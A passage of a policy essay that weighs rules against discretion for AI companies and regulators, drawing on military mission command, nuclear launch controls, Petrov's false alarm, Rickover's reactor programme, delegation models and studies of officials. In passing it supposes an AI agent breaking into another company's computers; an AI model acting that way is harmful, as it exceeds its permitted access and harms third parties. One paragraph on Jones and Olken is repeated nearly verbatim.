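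Hoge's situation was unusually well suited to discretion. He could see the bridge and estimate his worst likely loss within minutes, and that loss was small compared with the gain. An executive deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon can't put a similar limit on the damage.

Initiative can also create a danger that others have to deal with. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) describes the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940. Friedrich Kirchner's division got across and pushed on through the night without orders, while the divisions on either side were stuck. By morning Kirchner held a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks, and the French were about to attack. His superior, Heinz Guderian, rushed tanks over the river just in time. Historians tend to praise Kirchner's boldness, but Lythgoe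 gives as much credit to Guderian's staff, who had planned and rehearsed the crossing in detail and could reorganise it quickly.

The US Army casebook *16 Cases of Mission Command* (Wright, 2013) describes a more careful use of initiative. The Union general Samuel Curtis had orders to remove the threat that a Confederate militia posed to Missouri. In February 1862 he exceeded his authority by chasing the militia into Arkansas, because it could return if he only drove it over the border. He stopped just inside Arkansas because his supplies were more than 200 miles behind him. The Army chose these cases to teach its principles, so they can't show how often officers who exceed their orders make things worse.

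### Why armies struggle to adopt it

Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies in *Transforming Command* (2011). The Americans adopted mission command after defeat in Vietnam, the British after a hard-won victory in the Falklands, and the Israelis after poor performances in the 1973 war and in Lebanon. Shamir found that each army interpreted the German doctrine to suit its own culture, and then practised something different from what it had written down. Training, promotion policies, new technology and relations with politicians all contributed to the gap between written doctrine and practice.

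The evidence is stronger on how the armies adopted the doctrine than on how well it worked. *Review Essay* (Field) points out that Shamir's account largely stops in the 1990s and tests the doctrine against recent wars in only about 25 pages. Later American experience fits the argument, though. General Stephen Townsend, who oversaw the US Army's training and doctrine, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*. *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (Orsini, 2019) blames a lack of trust in the institution, where senior officers call for less micromanagement but detailed instructions keep coming.

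The Israeli army found that it could also delegate too much. In the 1956 Suez war its brigades fought almost independently, guided by little more than a statement of the commander's intent. Lythgoe writes that some brigades did well, but that they failed to support each other and often fired on their own side. For the 1967 war the army gave its higher commanders more control, and it won decisively. One division improvised as it advanced along the Sinai coast, while another carried out a tightly planned attack on a fortified position. Israel's enemies and equipment had also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of command style.

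Even the German army used less discretion than its reputation suggests. Stahel draws on a study by Marco Sigg, who found that junior officers in three wartime divisions seldom acted independently, partly because radio let their superiors direct them closely. In 1944 a German training chief put deviation from orders at 5% and adherence at 95%. Some senior generals, by contrast, ignored their instructions out of ambition or rivalry. They justified this by saying that their orders were "to destroy the enemy", an aim broad enough to excuse almost anything.

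### Claims about Ukraine and Russia in 2022

Ukraine's resistance in 2022 seemed to show the value of delegation. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former defence minister, told Fortune (2022) that "mission task command", which hands decisions to the lowest possible level, was at the core of Ukraine's military reform. *What National Culture Teaches Us About Mission Command*, in Small Wars Journal, reports that Russian officers kept to their orders even when this led to heavy losses, and that many Russian generals died because they went close to the front to direct their troops.

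Those claims need some caution. Zagorodnyuk ran the ministry during the reforms he praised. The presence of generals at the front is also weak evidence of rigid command, since Guderian was at the front when he saved Kirchner's division. *Russia's War in Ukraine* gives the size and make-up of the two forces as much attention as their command systems, and an army short of infantry may fail under any system.

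Ukraine had not fully changed how it commanded its forces either. After Oleksandr Syrskyi became commander-in-chief in 2024, The Kyiv Independent interviewed nine commanders, who described false reports, blame-shifting and orders to hold positions at the expense of lives. Syrskyi's predecessor, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, has said that the command structure Ukraine copied from NATO was not designed for a war on this scale. Militarnyi's *Zaluzhnyi* reports that the number of command bodies had roughly quadrupled by the summer of 2022. Delegation probably helped Ukraine in the first weeks, when small units had to react to scattered Russian columns, but nobody has shown how much.

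### Strict rules where mistakes are permanent

Armies that encourage initiative in battle still restrict it severely for some decisions. Rules of engagement set out when soldiers may use force, against whom and with which weapons. They nearly always leave room for self-defence, and a soldier at a checkpoint still has to judge whether an approaching driver is hostile or lost. For more serious decisions, the rules often specify who must approve them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's permission for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

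Controls on nuclear weapons are stricter still. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers check a launch order against sealed codes and then turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second launch centre has to do the same before the missiles will launch.

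These procedures guard against a rogue officer or a forged order, but not against a bad decision by the president, who can order a strike without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. The United States has thus left the most important decision, whether to strike, almost entirely to the president's discretion, while removing discretion from nearly everyone who would carry it out.

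Nuclear command leaves the decision to launch to the president because officers who each decided for themselves whether a war was justified would make a nuclear threat less believable, and one of them might start a war by mistake. But the arrangement is only as safe as the president's judgement. An AI company could make the same error by carefully checking the testing and paperwork for a release while leaving the final decision to a chief executive whom nobody can overrule.

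### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tension was high because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported it as a false alarm.

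Petrov reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, and the ground radars had picked up nothing. He was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He also thought his civilian education had mattered, while his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey.

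Petrov's story shows what a rule can miss, but it is weak evidence for letting officers override procedure. Petrov couldn't launch anything, and if he had passed the warning on, his superiors might have waited for the radars before acting. And people tell the story because he was right. Every warning of a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or the United States has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without thinking would also have been right every time.

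In November 1979, American officers exposed a false alarm by following procedure. A training program had made their computers show a massive Soviet attack, but the officers checked with the radar stations and satellites and found no missiles. A rule requiring a second, independent source of evidence would have supported Petrov's conclusion regardless of who was on duty.

An AI company's safety record can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a company took no care, and each release of a powerful model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe. It would still get through ten releases unharmed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Ten safe releases would therefore be very weak evidence of its executives' good judgement.

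### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982, relied on both good people and strict rules. He personally interviewed officers who applied, often harshly, and rejected many with excellent records. Those he accepted studied reactor physics and then trained on working reactors on land before going to sea. Rickover wanted a named person to be responsible for every piece of work. He thought that if nobody could point to that person, nobody had ever really been responsible.

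Operators then had to follow written procedures exactly. They were expected to understand the reasons for each step so that they would notice if it didn't fit the situation, but they generally needed a superior's approval to change it. Rickover also kept his own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, who reported directly to him. Their role was much like that of the officials who might work permanently in AI developers' offices under Schuett and colleagues' proposal.

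In several decades of running reactors, the Navy has never had an accident that released significant radiation. But its rules may have contributed to the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank during a deep dive in 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The reactor had probably shut down after a leak, and the restart procedure was slow because it was designed mainly to protect the reactor. Investigators never established the exact cause, but the Navy afterwards introduced a faster restart.

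AI developers could copy some of this, such as naming one person who answers for each safeguard and giving inspectors a separate reporting line. But Rickover warned Congress in 1979 against looking for a single secret in his programme, because each part depended on the others. AI researchers also can't yet describe in advance what would make a new model unsafe. Physicists could do this for reactors, so the programme could write procedures that were worth following exactly.

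### Comparing armies with AI companies and regulators

Military writers have begun to connect mission command with AI, but often to answer a different question. For example, *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) is about how soldiers should command with the help of AI. Whether an AI company can be trusted with the discretion that mission command gives an officer depends on how many of the doctrine's conditions the company meets.

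Officers are supposed to want what their commander wants. A regulator and an AI company both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the company also wants revenue and a lead over its rivals. A regulator that states an aim and leaves the method to the company is therefore taking a risk that Hoge's superiors did not take. Aims are closer inside a company, but "make AI benefit humanity" is about as broad as "destroy the enemy", and an executive could use it to justify either releasing a model or holding it back. A useful statement of intent would have to be narrower, such as "keeping a dangerous model's weights secure matters more than meeting a launch date".

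Armies also build a common understanding through years of schooling and exercises. Jensen and Kwon describe decision games and rehearsals that give soldiers shared examples, so that a short order means the same thing to everyone. AI executives, outside evaluators and government officials come from different professions and share few such examples. This would be one of the easier gaps to narrow. Officials and developers could rehearse what they would do if someone got past a model's safeguards, and agree beforehand who would call whom and what evidence would justify a shutdown. In June, Commerce and Anthropic had to work much of that out while the models were already switched off.

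Rivalry is a more serious difference. Two divisions in the same army may compete for supplies or glory, but a higher commander can order one to wait for the other. No one has that power over all the leading AI developers. They are more like the Israeli brigades in 1956, each of which did what seemed sensible to it but put the others in more danger. The Israelis dealt with this by strengthening the level of command above the brigades. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that could set the same limits for every developer, at least within one country.

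Speed is the usual reason for giving officers discretion, but it applies to only some decisions about AI. A developer plans a training run or a release over weeks or months and can call the regulator at any time. Under Army doctrine, a subordinate in that position should ask before departing from orders. An engineer who notices an AI agent breaking into another company's computers may have only minutes, and should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone.

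Similarly, two officers on a nuclear launch crew must agree before they can turn the keys, but either can refuse. AI companies could require two independent approvals to release a dangerous model, while letting any one of several people halt it. False alarms would cost some money and annoy customers, but that is acceptable if the alternative is an error that nobody can reverse. The argument is weaker for models that hospitals or power companies rely on, because switching those off could itself do serious harm.

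Military command and AI governance differ most in discipline. A general who loses confidence in a subordinate can usually remove them at once, and military law makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order. A regulator can fine an AI company or perhaps block its model, but it can't replace the chief executive with someone more careful. Employees who dislike a safety decision can leave for a competitor, taking much of what they know with them. Armies can give their officers so much freedom partly because they have so many ways to take it back.

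## How much depends on the competence and values of those who decide

If nobody can easily take discretion back from an AI executive, a great deal depends on who receives it. Armies treat competence as a precondition for delegating. But someone can be competent and still want the wrong thing, or mean well and misjudge a risk. Economists have a simple model of delegation that separates the two problems.

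### A model of delegation

In the late 1970s, Bengt Holmström set out the problem of delegating a decision to someone who knows more than the person in authority but has somewhat different aims. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed it in 1991.

Suppose the decision is how widely to release a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (nobody outside the company) to 1 (everyone). The right answer depends on how dangerous the model is, and every point on the scale is equally likely to be right. The company's executives can see the right answer, but they always prefer a release that is wider by an amount b, because it brings in more money. The loss is the square of the gap between the actual release and the right one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

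A regulator that knew nothing about the particular model could fix the release at 0.5 every time, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it left the choice to the executives, they would overshoot by b every time and the loss would be b². With b = 0.2 the loss is 0.040, so these biased but informed executives do better than the rule. They would do worse if b were above about 0.29.

The regulator can improve on both results by leaving the executives free below a ceiling. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), which restates the classic result, puts the best ceiling at 1 − b, or 0.8 in this example. The executives then go 0.2 too far whenever the right answer is below 0.6, and choose 0.8 whenever it is higher. Since 0.8 is halfway between 0.6 and 1, their choice is right on average in the cases where the ceiling stops them. For b up to 0.5, the loss is

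(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

where the first term covers the cases below the ceiling and the second covers the rest. At b = 0.2 the loss is about 0.029.

A regulator could also keep the decision and ask the executives for advice. But the regulator knows that executives who want a wider release have a reason to exaggerate, so it can't believe a precise answer. With b = 0.2, they can credibly tell it only whether the right answer is above or below 0.1. The loss is then about 0.061, and the regulator would do better to let the executives decide.

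| Bias b | Fixed rule | Regulator decides on the executives' advice | Full discretion | Discretion under the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The bias b represents the executives' values. To represent their competence, suppose their estimates are also wrong by a random amount with variance s². The expected loss under full discretion is then b² + s². With b = 0.2 and s = 0.25, that is 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.1025, and the fixed rule does better. Even executives who wanted exactly what the public wanted would do worse than the rule if their errors had s = 0.3, because their expected loss would be 0.09.

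These figures assume that people act on their estimates without allowing for their unreliability. If the unbiased executives knew that s was 0.3, they could instead act on a value about halfway between 0.5 and their own estimate, which would reduce their loss to about 0.043. Poor judgement therefore does worse than a rule mainly when the people exercising it are overconfident.

Whoever writes the rule also needs to be competent. If the regulator misjudged the average case and fixed the release at 0.7, the loss under the rule would be 1/12 + 0.2² ≈ 0.123, which is greater than the loss under the biased executives with their errors of 0.25.

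Delegates should have more freedom the better their information is and the closer their aims are to those of whoever delegates to them. A ceiling on what they may choose is useful against a known upward bias, but it does less about errors, because people also err on the low side. Officials may have the opposite bias from companies, since the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a delay, and limiting that bias would require a floor instead.

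Some of this depends on the model's simple assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that allowing a continuous range of choices is best when the two sides' aims are close enough, but a continuous range is not always best. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example in which the right action is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and the delegate prefers an action 0.1 higher. Allowing only those two choices produces the right action every time, which no ceiling can do. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that the best limits also become more complicated when a decision has several dimensions, as a release does, since it involves safeguards and timing as well as the number of users.

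The squared loss is the least realistic assumption for frontier AI, because it treats releasing a model too widely as no more harmful than releasing it too narrowly by the same amount. If a wide release could cause a catastrophe, the best ceiling would be lower than 1 − b. The model also assumes that the regulator will keep to its ceiling when a company presses for an exception. Kydland and Prescott described the difficulty of keeping such commitments.

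### Three studies of officials with more or less freedom

The model does not specify how large the biases and errors of real officials are. Researchers have measured the effects of giving officials more or less freedom in ordinary government work.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the regulator normally chose which industrial plants to inspect. In the experiment, the regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group but had to allocate the extra visits at random. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, each treated plant was certain to get one of these extra inspections in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year.

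The treated plants complied only slightly more. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, because the regulator had been concentrating on the plants it suspected. Half the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while those it thought dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's choices, and calculated that its targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as random ones, even though its information about pollution was poor.

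The officials in Gujarat chose where to inspect, while the legal limits on emissions stayed the same. An AI regulator could copy this by setting fixed duties for every leading developer and letting its staff choose which models and safeguards to examine closely. The threefold estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experiment's finding that the extra random visits achieved little.

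*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, with some 600 officials who bought supplies such as paper and pens for government offices. The experiment randomly divided them into four groups. One group got more autonomy, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents auditors could demand. A second could earn bonuses for buying at good prices, a third got both changes, and a fourth got neither.

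Officials with more autonomy paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. The saving was larger where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses alone did little, except where auditors approved purchases promptly. The strict checks had moved discretion from the buyers to the auditors, who had less reason to care about the price.

VoxDev's *Autonomy* warns that greater freedom for buyers might in time attract dishonest people to the job, an effect that an experiment on officials already in post can't measure. It also recommends rigorous audits after each purchase.

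*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) compared independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project was complete with a survey of how organisations managed their staff, covering about 4,700 public projects run by 63 Nigerian government organisations. In the working paper, one standard deviation more autonomy was associated with an 18% higher completion rate, and one standard deviation more monitoring and incentives with a 14% lower rate. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams) later found the same pattern in 3,600 projects in Ghana. Neither study was an experiment, and organisations with unusually capable staff may have been more willing to give them autonomy.

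The studies are good evidence that officials who are capable enough do better with some freedom than under rigid controls, even where corruption is a serious worry. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI. The officials in Nigeria and Punjab started out under many controls, so the studies measured what happened when heavy supervision became lighter, whereas AI developers start with very little supervision. A bad purchase of paper also costs little, and the buyer can do better next time.

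### When experienced judgement deserves trust

Psychologists consider repeated chances to learn central to expert judgement. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen, and long practice at reading those signs with quick, clear feedback.

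Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. By contrast, the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term political forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blamed the task, arguing that large historical events are too complex to predict.

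Decisions about frontier AI vary widely when set against these conditions.

| Decision | Are there reliable signs? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt has got past a model's filters | Usually | Yes, often within minutes |
| Whether to stop an agent that is behaving strangely | Often | Fairly, once engineers examine the logs |
| Whether a model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon | Few, and experts dispute them | No, studies take months |
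| Whether releasing a model risks a catastrophe | Unknown | No, until it is too late |
| How rivals or foreign governments would respond to a pause | Weak | Slow and ambiguous |

An engineer who has dealt with hundreds of attempted jailbreaks can probably be trusted to judge the next one. A chief executive deciding on a release has taken part in perhaps a few dozen launches, each of a different model, and none has ended in the disaster they are trying to foresee. Even a decision that looks careful, such as Amodei's six-week training delay, may bring no useful feedback, because nobody is likely to find out whether it reduces the risk.

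Much of the argument against pausing depends on forecasts that are very hard to get right. Karnofsky believes that some rivals would exploit a pause. He may be correct, but this is a prediction about competition and politics, where experience tends to increase people's confidence faster than their accuracy. The same is true of the prediction that a pause would lead others to stop.

Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. An AI executive could make a similar mistake by hurrying a release, convinced that a rival will race. The rival sees the release and speeds up, and the executive takes this as proof that the prediction was right.

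Kahneman and Klein also found that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors may be very good with figures such as unpaid bills but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Someone who can predict how well a larger model will perform may have no special skill in judging what a terrorist could do with it. Colleagues who have seen their performance predictions come true may trust their judgement about terrorism too readily. Confidence is a poor guide, because people feel sure when their evidence fits together, even if it is thin.

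Research comparing human judgement with simple formulas offers some support for rules, but less for a numerical threshold for AI release than for a formula that predicts which borrowers will repay a loan. In 136 studies, mostly of medical and psychological predictions, formulas did better in 63 and about equally well in 65, and people did clearly better in only eight. Formulas do well largely because they treat the same evidence the same way each time. But building a reliable formula requires a measurable outcome, many similar past cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon, and AI regulators have none of these for catastrophic risk.

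If neither formulas nor intuition is reliable, decision-makers can at least organise their judgement better. Klein's "premortem" asks a team to imagine that its plan has already failed disastrously. Each member spends two minutes writing down why, and the leader reads out a reason first. This makes it easier to criticise a plan at a stage when doubters in most organisations have gone quiet. A company could run a premortem before each major release with little time or effort, but someone would still have to be willing to act on the concerns raised.

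Klein stresses that true experts are good at noticing when a case doesn't fit any pattern they know. That skill is a much stronger reason to let experienced staff halt something than to let them approve a release that the tests have left in doubt, because they can recognise that a case is strange without knowing how it will turn out.

### How much difference one leader makes

If institutions and competition largely determined what an organisation did, the judgement of the person at the top would matter little. This is hard to test, because organisations often change leaders when things are going badly. To avoid this problem, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have economic causes.

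In "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005), Jones and Olken studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents. They had enough data for 57 such deaths from 1945 to 2000. They compared each country's average growth in the years before and after the death, and found that the changes were larger than the normal ups and downs. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would leave a country about 16% richer after ten years.

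The effect came from autocracies. Growth did not change detectably when democratic leaders died, and among autocrats the effects were largest where no party or legislature could contest the leader's decisions. Jones and Olken therefore concluded that leaders matter where other institutions are weak. But successive democratic leaders may also resemble each other, and Jones and Olken note that their test can't detect a leader's influence if the next leader would do much the same.

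An AI company whose chief executive makes the final decision on releases is closer to an autocracy than to a democracy in this respect, so replacing a careful chief executive with a careless one could change its conduct a great deal. The comparison is loose, since companies face competitors and laws that dictators don't, and economic growth is very different from catastrophic risk. But it gives supporters of discretion a reason to care about who holds it, and supporters of rules a reason to think that constraints can make the choice of person less important.

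Jones and Olken's finding that leaders matter doesn't show which leaders are good, as Easterly and Pennings point out in *Leader Value Added*. In *Shrinking dictators*, they found that growth during a leader's time in office is mostly uninformative about the leader's own contribution. Suppose leaders' contributions to average growth have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and all other influences combined have a standard deviation of 3 points. Leaders then account for 1.5² / (1.5² + 3²) = 20% of the variance. If growth under one president is 5 points above normal, the best estimate is that the president added 20% of that, or 1 point.

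### Choosing people for their values

When a record reveals so little, organisations try to judge character directly, and they do it badly. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and watched them in field tests. He felt he knew each one and could predict how they would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as certain about the next candidate. Rickover's confidence in his own interviews may have been better founded, but nobody tested his judgement by having him take some of the officers he had rejected.

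Researchers can measure some values indirectly. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked Indian students to roll a die repeatedly in private and paid them according to the scores they reported. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but students whose totals were very unlikely to be honest were more likely to want government jobs. Among government nurses who played the same game, those with suspiciously high scores were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

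Hanna and Wang also found that choosing the ablest applicants would not have changed the average level of dishonesty, so an employer that wants both competence and integrity has to look for each separately. But the kind of person who applies varies by country. When Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study in Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries, the students who preferred public service were the more honest ones. An institution's reputation seems to affect who wants to join it, which is a reason for a new AI regulator to be strict about integrity from the start.

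A die game measures whether people cheat for small sums. The people who decide about frontier AI may be scrupulously honest and still have values that the public doesn't share, such as a belief that their own company must develop advanced AI first. They could pass any honesty test because they hold those values sincerely.

Uncertainty about values strengthens the case for a ceiling. In the release decision, suppose half the possible chief executives have no bias and the other half have a bias of 0.4, but nobody can tell them apart. Full discretion would produce a loss of 0 with the first kind and 0.16 with the second, an average of 0.08. That is hardly better than the fixed rule's 0.083, even though the average bias is still only 0.2. A single ceiling of about 0.72 would reduce the average loss to 0.044. It would occasionally constrain the unbiased executives, but would add very little to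 the average loss under them.

*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, shows that if the person delegating is sufficiently averse to large losses, the best policy is to set the same ceiling for every delegate, whatever the mix of biases among them. For frontier AI, where the largest losses could be catastrophic, this result counts against giving a company extra freedom because its leaders seem more responsible than their rivals.

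### Whether power changes people

Even if a company or government chose the right person to decide, that person might change. *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) studied this through experiments in which each leader decided how to divide real money with followers. Some options gave the leader more but left the group as a whole with less.

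In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took the harmful options more often when they had more followers. Giving them more discretion, in the form of more options to choose from, had the same effect. In the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' honesty beforehand and followed their decisions over time. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

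Other psychologists found that the effect depends on the person. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, reported that power made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. If this is right, selecting decision-makers for their character can help after all. But the two studies differ on how far good character protects people, and both relied partly on games or short exercises that are very unlike running a company for ten years.

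The leader of an AI company also faces pressures that no laboratory experiment reproduces. They spend years among colleagues whose wealth depends on the company, and they repeatedly hear that its success is good for the world. Saunders's worry about bias applies even to a leader whose character hasn't changed. Removing a leader whom colleagues no longer trust can also be difficult. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was back within days.

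These findings support limited terms and outside checks more than any particular method of choosing leaders. They also apply to officials. A regulator who can shut down a famous company's product has great power, and a large, careful staff won't help if the decision belongs to one person whom nobody can question.

### Whether regulators can hire the experts

Officials usually have less to gain from a release than executives do, so their b in the model may be smaller. But their s is likely to be larger, because most of the expertise is in the companies. How far governments can close the gap in expertise depends mainly on whom they can hire.

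Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring AI experts into government. The standard pay scale for US civil servants stopped at $195,200 in 2025. That June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive disputed that description, but leading researchers could still earn far more than any government would pay them. At about the same time, the whole annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, was £66 million.

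The British institute nevertheless shows that a government can recruit good people. By 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers will accept lower pay for work they think is important, especially if it gives them early access to the leading models. The American equivalent has been less stable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. That June, the Commerce Department redirected the institute's work and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

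Congress dealt with a similar pay problem after the savings and loan crisis, when a 1989 law let several bank regulators set salaries outside the normal scale so that they could compete with banks for staff. An AI regulator could have the same freedom, and it would need few people because there are few developers. Employing 20 specialists for each of the five largest companies, at an average of $500,000 per specialist, would cost $50 million a year. A levy of about 0.3% of the spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would cover this cost.

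More money would not fully solve a regulator's staffing problem, because the scarcest experts are those who have worked on the newest models, and they learned what they know inside the companies. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly after they leave. Many still hold shares in a former employer, have friends there, or hope to return. Hiring them would make a regulator more competent but might also bring in some of the industry's bias.

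Under the model's assumptions, hiring a former company researcher could still be worthwhile. An outsider with no bias but errors of s = 0.25 would produce a loss of 0.0625. A former company researcher with b = 0.2 and s = 0.05 would produce a loss of 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.0425. The regulator could reduce the researcher's bias by requiring them to sell their shares and barring them from work on their former employer's models. It could not reduce the outsider's errors as quickly, because that would take years of experience training AI.

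Governments can also rely on outside experts. METR's criticism of Anthropic's first Risk Report is evidence that people outside AI companies can competently examine the companies' claims about risk if they get enough access. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would employ specialists at private-sector salaries. But officials would still have to recognise a poor verifier and decide whether to act on a warning.

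At the end of 2026, the US government probably has enough expertise to test a handful of AI models for known dangers such as hacking. It has yet to show that it could judge whether a developer's whole case for safety is sound, and its slow negotiations over Fable 5's safeguards in June give some reason to doubt it. A law that gave officials more discretion before they had more specialists would leave them relying on the companies' advice, which in the model can be worse than letting the companies decide.

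## Holding people to account for discretionary decisions

An executive with authority to release an AI model can make a terrible decision without breaking any rule, so anyone who reviews the decision afterwards needs another standard to judge it against. By contrast, a driver doing 80 miles per hour under a limit of 70 has broken a rule, and nobody has to ask whether speeding was a sensible choice.

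Judging a decision by its result is unreliable, because people judge badly once they know the result. In 1995 the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood. The scholars told them that the expense was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Among people who had to decide in advance, 24% wanted the precaution. Others saw the same evidence but also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% of them thought the city should have paid. Telling people to ignore hindsight did not help. This is one reason courts often look mainly at how someone reached a decision.

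### Courts that examine the reasons

A 1946 statute lets American judges set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary", "capricious" or "an abuse of discretion". The Supreme Court explained the test in 1983, after the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that made carmakers fit airbags or automatic seat belts. Officials had concluded that most carmakers would choose belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court said this did not justify giving up on airbags, and that officials had not even considered requiring airbags alone.

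Under this test, officials must look at the relevant evidence and explain how it led to their choice. They fail if they ignore an important part of the problem or give an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges do not ask whether they would have made the same choice. They consider only the reasons officials gave at the time, so a lawyer can't defend a careless decision with a better argument later.

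Written reasons can also expose a false explanation. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The Commerce Secretary said the answers would help to enforce voting rights, but his department's own documents showed that he had wanted to add the question before he looked for a justification.

The June order against Anthropic's models would have suited this kind of review, because officials gave different reasons to different people. But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from such review. A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, which is usually harder than showing that the reasons were poor. Even a company that wins under the ordinary test may gain little, since officials can often make the same decision again with a better explanation.

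Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that company directors informed themselves before making a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this presumption, the court will generally not review the merits of the decision, however badly it turned out.

A court can also fault directors for how they made a decision that looks good. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $37. They decided in two hours, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the agreement or asking how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1985 that they had been grossly negligent. A year later, Delaware let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies have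 done so.

Directors can still be liable for making no real attempt to oversee the company. In 2019 the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about safety problems. The directors of an AI company who never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests would be in a similar position. If they read the results and then made a poor decision, a shareholder would have a much weaker case.

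OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so members of the public cannot use it to challenge a release they think is reckless.

### Judging the process or the result

Psychologists have tested whether people make better decisions when they expect to explain how they decided or when they expect others to judge the result. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability often did not help. People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to say it, and those who had already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it.

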